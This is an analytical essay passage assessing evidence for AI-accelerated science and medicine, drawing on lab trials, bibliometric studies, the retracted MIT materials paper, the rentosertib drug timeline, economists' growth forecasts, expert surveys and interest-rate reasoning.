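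The best evidence on bench work is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but chance could explain this difference too. Good advice apparently did little for people who had not yet learned the manual skills. Trained biologists might benefit more from AI than novices did, and the models of 2026 are much stronger.

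Robots can remove part of that obstacle. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds of experiments and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40% compared with the best earlier method. This is the closest thing so far to Amodei's virtual biologist, since the model planned each round from the results of the last. However, the task suits robots unusually well because the reactions are small, quick and easy to measure, and thousands can run side by side. A study of ageing in mice has none of those advantages.

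### More papers on fewer topics

Observational studies cover far more scientists, but have trouble separating AI's effect from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for a study that Nature published in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where data are already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions.

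Ambitious scientists with good funding probably took up AI early, which would explain some of the threefold difference. The study also goes back to 1980, so much of the AI in it is ordinary machine learning. But a narrower range of topics would be a problem for Amodei's argument in particular, because he credits most progress to about one discovery a year, often from a scrappy project outside the mainstream. In the Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model, AI frees the best people to work on questions far from existing knowledge, but past AI tools seem to have drawn them closer to it.

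Language models have also raised the number of papers researchers produce. In a December 2025 paper in Science, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors on three large preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review. After authors appeared to start using language models, they posted between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The gains tended to be largest for researchers whose first language was probably not English, which suggests that much of the time saved was in writing. Complex prose used to be a modest sign of a good paper, but in papers written with AI it had become a sign of a weaker one. Reviewers therefore have more papers to judge and can rely less on the writing to decide which deserve their time.

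### The paper that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists thought they had much better evidence than this. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released a working paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American company that develops new materials. He wrote that the company had introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. He also reported that the most productive scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because they were worse at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test.

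Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just shared the Nobel Prize in economics, called the paper fantastic, and his colleague David Autor told The Wall Street Journal he was "floored". The paper seemed to settle a question that the models leave open, which is how much AI speeds up real research from the first idea to the product. The gains it reported also shrank at each later stage, as an economist who believes in bottlenecks would expect.

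In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and whether the company's laboratory existed as described. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. In May the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the preprint site to remove the paper. The student had left by then. MIT did not disclose the review's findings, citing privacy law.

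None of the paper's numbers can be used as evidence. Its general idea, that AI produces candidates and people judge them, is still plausible, but it was plausible before the paper, and Agrawal and Gans reach a similar conclusion without its data. The episode is a reason to be wary of evidence that fits expectations too well. There still seems to be no large randomised study of AI inside a company's laboratory.

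### Rentosertib

In drug development, dates are available for almost every stage of at least one case, that of rentosertib. The drug is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target protein and another to design molecules that would block it. Its chemists then had to make and test fewer than 80 molecules.

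| Stage | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and choosing a molecule | early 2021 | 18 months |
| Remaining tests before human trials | early 2022 | about 12 months |
| Phase I, up to the first Phase IIa patient | mid-2023 | about 16 months |
| Phase IIa, up to the first results | November 2024 | about 17 months |
| Wait for the first Phase III patient | September 2026 | 22 months |
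| Phase III and review | 2029 or 2030, if all goes well | 3 to 4 years (expected) |

Insilico found a target and a molecule in a year and a half, a stage that typically takes several years. But the company then waited longer between Phase IIa and Phase III than it had spent finding the drug.

If the lead investigator's estimate of three to four years is right, rentosertib will have taken 10 to 11 years from the start of the project to approval, roughly 1.4 times as fast as the typical drug described earlier, which takes about 15. Part of the difference is that approval would arrive about eight years after the first human trial instead of the usual ten. AI may have had little to do with that part, because Insilico ran the early trials in New Zealand and China, where companies can often start them sooner than in the United States.

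The Phase IIa results, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, are promising but uncertain. The trial gave 71 Chinese patients a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, although some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.

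The published margins of error imply that the true difference could be about 130 millilitres above or below the estimate of about 119, so the drug may have no effect. The effect size is about 0.6, which by the rule given earlier takes roughly 43 patients per arm to detect reliably, more than twice as many as this trial had. If the result is confirmed, the drug would be better than average, but far less effective than the unmistakable cures on which Amodei bases his hopes for one-year trials.

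### How often drugs found with AI succeed

One drug cannot show whether AI picks better candidates in general. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, made the first proper count of drugs from biotech companies built around AI. They included a drug if AI had found its target, designed its molecule or suggested a new use for it.

| Phase | AI drugs that passed | Rate | Plausible range | Usual rate |
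|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69% to 96% | 47% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 28% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts. The AI drugs did better in Phase I than chance could easily explain, but ten drugs are far too few to tell whether they did better in Phase II.

In a larger and more recent analysis of about 100 candidates, the bank Goldman Sachs found an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically, according to *Must AI cure cancer?*. The biggest gains were in Phases I and II. At 10%, companies would have to start ten drugs in Phase I for each one that reached patients, instead of 15. This improvement is useful but smaller than the earlier figures suggested, since raising the Phase I rate to 88% with AI would alone bring the overall rate to about 12%.

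The definition could account for some of the gain. Goldman, too, counted cases where AI matched an existing drug to a new disease, and existing drugs have often already passed safety tests. In February 2020 researchers at the AI company BenevolentAI suggested that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID-19. American regulators allowed its emergency use that November and fully approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. Few new molecules could go from an idea to approval in just over two years. Goldman also counted drugs aimed at well-known targets, which are more likely to succeed whoever designs the molecule.

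People in the industry can't agree on what an AI drug is. The Century of Biology complains that asking whether regulators have approved one yet leads to an elaborate argument about words. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which succeeded in Phase III trials in 2025, came from software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so only some lists of AI drugs include it. Failures are also hard to classify. Recursion, one of the first companies to build its research around AI, dropped its leading drug for a brain blood-vessel disorder in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. The drug was an old compound that AI had helped match to the disease.

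Improving drugs' success rates matters more than making discovery cheaper. Work before human trials accounts for about 7% of companies' direct spending on a successful drug, according to a US government report cited in The Century of Biology. By Jones's formula, making that work free and instant would yield at most 1.16 times as much progress per dollar. Raising the overall success rate from 6.7% to 10% would yield about 1.5 times as many drugs from the same number of trials.

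Goldman also projects that AI could bring drugs to market 20% to 25% sooner, saving about three years. Half of the saving would come from faster discovery, and much of the rest from finding patients and analysing data more quickly. This would make the process 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast, which is close to the speed-up for rentosertib but far below tenfold.

All of these drugs began with AI that is now badly out of date. Insilico started its search in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, using specialised systems that could not plan an experiment or run a research programme. The results are therefore a fair test of the claim that AI has already transformed medicine, but they are only weak evidence about what powerful AI would do. If a company started developing a drug with the models of mid-2026 and kept to rentosertib's timetable, it would have Phase IIa results in late 2031 and approval in 2036 or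 2037. Those Phase IIa results would be the first good chance to see whether the drug works well enough for later trials to be much shorter.

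## Surveys, forecasts and market prices

Drugs designed with today's AI will not finish their trials until the 2030s. Until then, the debate depends partly on forecasts, and most numerical forecasts are about economic growth rather than medicine.

In February 2025 Cowen guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, and stressed that this was "very much a guess". He noted that American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year despite enormous changes in technology, and said he could not fully explain why.

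If incomes grow by 2% a year without AI, someone earning $100,000 today would earn $181,000 in 30 years. If AI raised growth to 2.5%, they would earn $210,000, which is 16% more and about what they would have earned seven years later without AI. By this measure the difference is modest, though Cowen thinks compounding would make the world very different within a few decades.

### Other economists' numbers

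*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews more formal estimates by several economists. The table includes forecasts by Daron Acemoglu, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, and by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which a University of Pennsylvania group uses to study economic policy. The ten-year totals compound the annual figures, except Penn Wharton's, which is its own projection for 2035.

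| Forecast | What AI raises | Points a year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | GDP | no annual figure | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Cowen | GDP | 0.5 | 5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 | 5% to 14% |

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks AI can help with are worth little, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably. He later lowered the ten-year total from 0.71% to 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel started from the tasks that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with the help of other software.

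These forecasts are weak evidence against Amodei because they mostly leave out the faster scientific progress he predicts. Acemoglu excluded transformative scientific discoveries, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

Economists who assume much stronger AI get much higher growth estimates. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has modelled an economy in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

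### The same question for economists and AI specialists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They asked everyone to forecast economic growth under the same assumptions about AI, because it is hard to tell from separate forecasts whether people disagree about AI or about the economy.

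Respondents forecast average annual growth in US GDP for the five years up to 2030 and the five years up to 2050. They gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days.

| Median forecast of annual growth | To 2030, overall | To 2050, overall | To 2050, rapid scenario |
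|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario resembles Amodei's "powerful AI", and economists gave it an average probability of 14%. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s even if that scenario happened. Firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology by then, so slow adoption probably doesn't fully explain the low forecast.

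The economists' written reasons also include ageing populations, wars, and shortages of energy and chips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Some thought very capable AI might lead many people to stop working, which would reduce GDP. But the economists agreed that AI could contribute most to growth through research and development, the opposite of what Erdil and Barnett argue.

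Economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer, ran from 1% to 7%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. Most came from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cowen called the survey the best set of estimates available.

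Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147, or 3%, completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Just two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known, which included Nobel Prize winners. When measuring disagreement, the researchers capped growth forecasts at 10%, so the results understate how far the highest forecasts differ from the rest.

### When AI might outperform professionals

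The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined this as AI on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

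- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Experts' overall chances were therefore about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

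The typical expert on the panel is far more cautious than Amodei, who thinks powerful AI is likely by mid-2028 if current trends continue. But Amodei's definition requires AI to be better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, while the panel's covers every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could run biological research before it could outperform the best teachers or sales managers.

The panel has also underestimated some recent progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, within a year of the paper's publication. In the 2026 survey, experts expected that by December the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A preview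 of an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Its coauthors include Korinek and Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who expects AI's large gains to come late.

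According to Park's Korean summary of the report (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff said in August when AI would be technically able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it. Only half of the adults answered about 2030, and the rest about 2027. The percentages exclude "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of adults gave, depending on the question. With those answers included, only about a third of adults expected a Nobel-level discovery. The published figure rose from 39% in August to 44% in a second survey in September.

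Anthropic's staff may know more than the public about what is coming, since they use the newest models every day. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and Anthropic's success benefits its employees. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults. The staff's experience may not apply to other work, such as drug trials, which offer few time savings that large.

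The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Median GDP growth in 2030 was 5.4% for adults and 17.1% for staff. The staff median is higher than growth in Anthropic's most extreme published scenario, which Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) puts at about 15%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) reports that GDP would be $34.1 trillion in 2030 under the company's modest scenario.

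The 5.4% and 17.1% figures come from a model that converts beliefs about AI at work into growth, and nobody forecast either number. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth up to 2030, the median answer was 2.4%. The surveys used different people, dates and periods, but much of the gap probably comes from the model's conversion, which respondents might not accept.

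The use of a single model also helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the source of the dispute. Park reports that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between staff and the public. But the model treats everyone's answers alike, so it can capture little of the disagreement about economic effects that Karger and colleagues found among experts.

### No forecast of cures

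None of these questions tests Amodei's medical forecast. A Nobel-level discovery can take a long time to help patients. In 1996 James Allison and colleagues reported that blocking a protein on immune cells made mice reject tumours, work for which Allison later shared a Nobel Prize. American regulators approved the first cancer drug based on that work in 2011. The 91% of staff who expect such a discovery by 2030 could therefore be right even if there are no new cures by 2035.

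The closest survey seems to be one described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It asked experts what share of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario, which included new cancer cures, as the best description of 2030. Their average answer was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the report after readers pointed out the error. A panellist who was sure the scenario would not happen could still expect a few colleagues to choose it. The scenario also combined cures with progress in many other areas, so even its probability would have been little guide to the chance of new cancer cures.

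LEAP has separately asked what share of sales of recently approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. That share could reach 100% without medicine advancing any faster, if every company used AI and trials took as long as before. A better question would be how likely a measurable result is by a given date, such as a halving of American cancer death rates by 2038.

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their three greatest hopes for AI, the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported. It was the most popular of 17 options, but the result doesn't show how likely respondents thought such cures were.

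### What interest rates imply

Unlike survey respondents, who lose nothing if they are wrong, investors can lose a lot of money. Cowen wrote in 2025 that market prices did not reflect an expectation of very rapid transformation, even though traders knew about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why interest rates should reflect such an expectation.

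People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. If many people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) rise. Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to people when they are twice as rich. If incomes grow by 10% a year, they double in about seven years, so people will lend $100 now only if they get back at least $200 after seven years. That takes an interest rate of about 10%. If people also want an extra 1% a year simply for waiting, the rate is

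real interest rate = 1% + expected growth

With growth of 2% the rate is 3%, and with growth of 10% it is 11%.

A 30-year bond covers years both before and after AI speeds up growth. The next table shows what its rate would be if there were a chance that growth would jump from 2% to 10% ten years from now and stay there.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
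| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

For most of 2025 the US government paid roughly 2.5% above inflation to borrow for 30 years, which suggests that investors were far from certain of explosive growth. But a 10% chance of such growth would add only 0.3 points to the rate, which is too little to distinguish from everything else that affects it. Low rates are therefore compatible with the 14% chance that economists gave the rapid scenario.

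In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues wrote that long-term rates could be low either because transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets are badly wrong about it. The second explanation is easier to believe if few traders have thought seriously about transformative AI. Traders who expect extinction could never collect on a bet that it will happen. Those who expect explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but they may lose money for years before anyone else agrees with them, and they are few compared with the pension funds and insurers that buy such bonds.

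Rates can also rise for other reasons. The American 30-year real rate was about 1.5% when the essay appeared in January 2023 and had risen by about one percentage point by 2025. Government borrowing and central bank policy probably explain much of that rise. AI companies and their suppliers now also borrow heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not the data centres make the economy grow faster.

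Another objection, which matters more for medicine, is that economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) puts it. People who expect only more of the goods they already have may save less, but people who expect valuable new goods may save more to buy them. Someone who thought a treatment for ageing would go on sale in 2035 for $200,000 would have a strong reason to save, and someone who expected to live to 150 would have a much longer retirement to pay for. This extra saving would push interest rates down, so Amodei's medical predictions could partly cancel the effect of his economic ones. GDP also leaves out most of the value of better health, so cancer deaths could fall sharply with little effect on growth or interest rates.

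### Forecasters who changed their minds

In February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that slow diffusion was an excuse. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

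Erdil saw the same results and remained more cautious. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Cowen has also kept his estimate of half a percentage point.

Other forecasters have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, researchers at the AI Futures Project, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) made them slightly earlier again. These reversals show how much the dates depend on recent news, though they are not necessarily mistakes, since a good forecaster should respond to surprises in either direction.

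A survey average can change simply because different people answered. LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same people again. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

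When several people change their forecasts at once, they may all be reacting to the same evidence. The mathematical results of 2026 are a good reason to expect stronger AI sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect shorter drug trials.

People who forecast AI well may also be no better than others at predicting its effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the following five years. The technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Even businesses at first had trouble predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that from 2023 they adopted it more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster.
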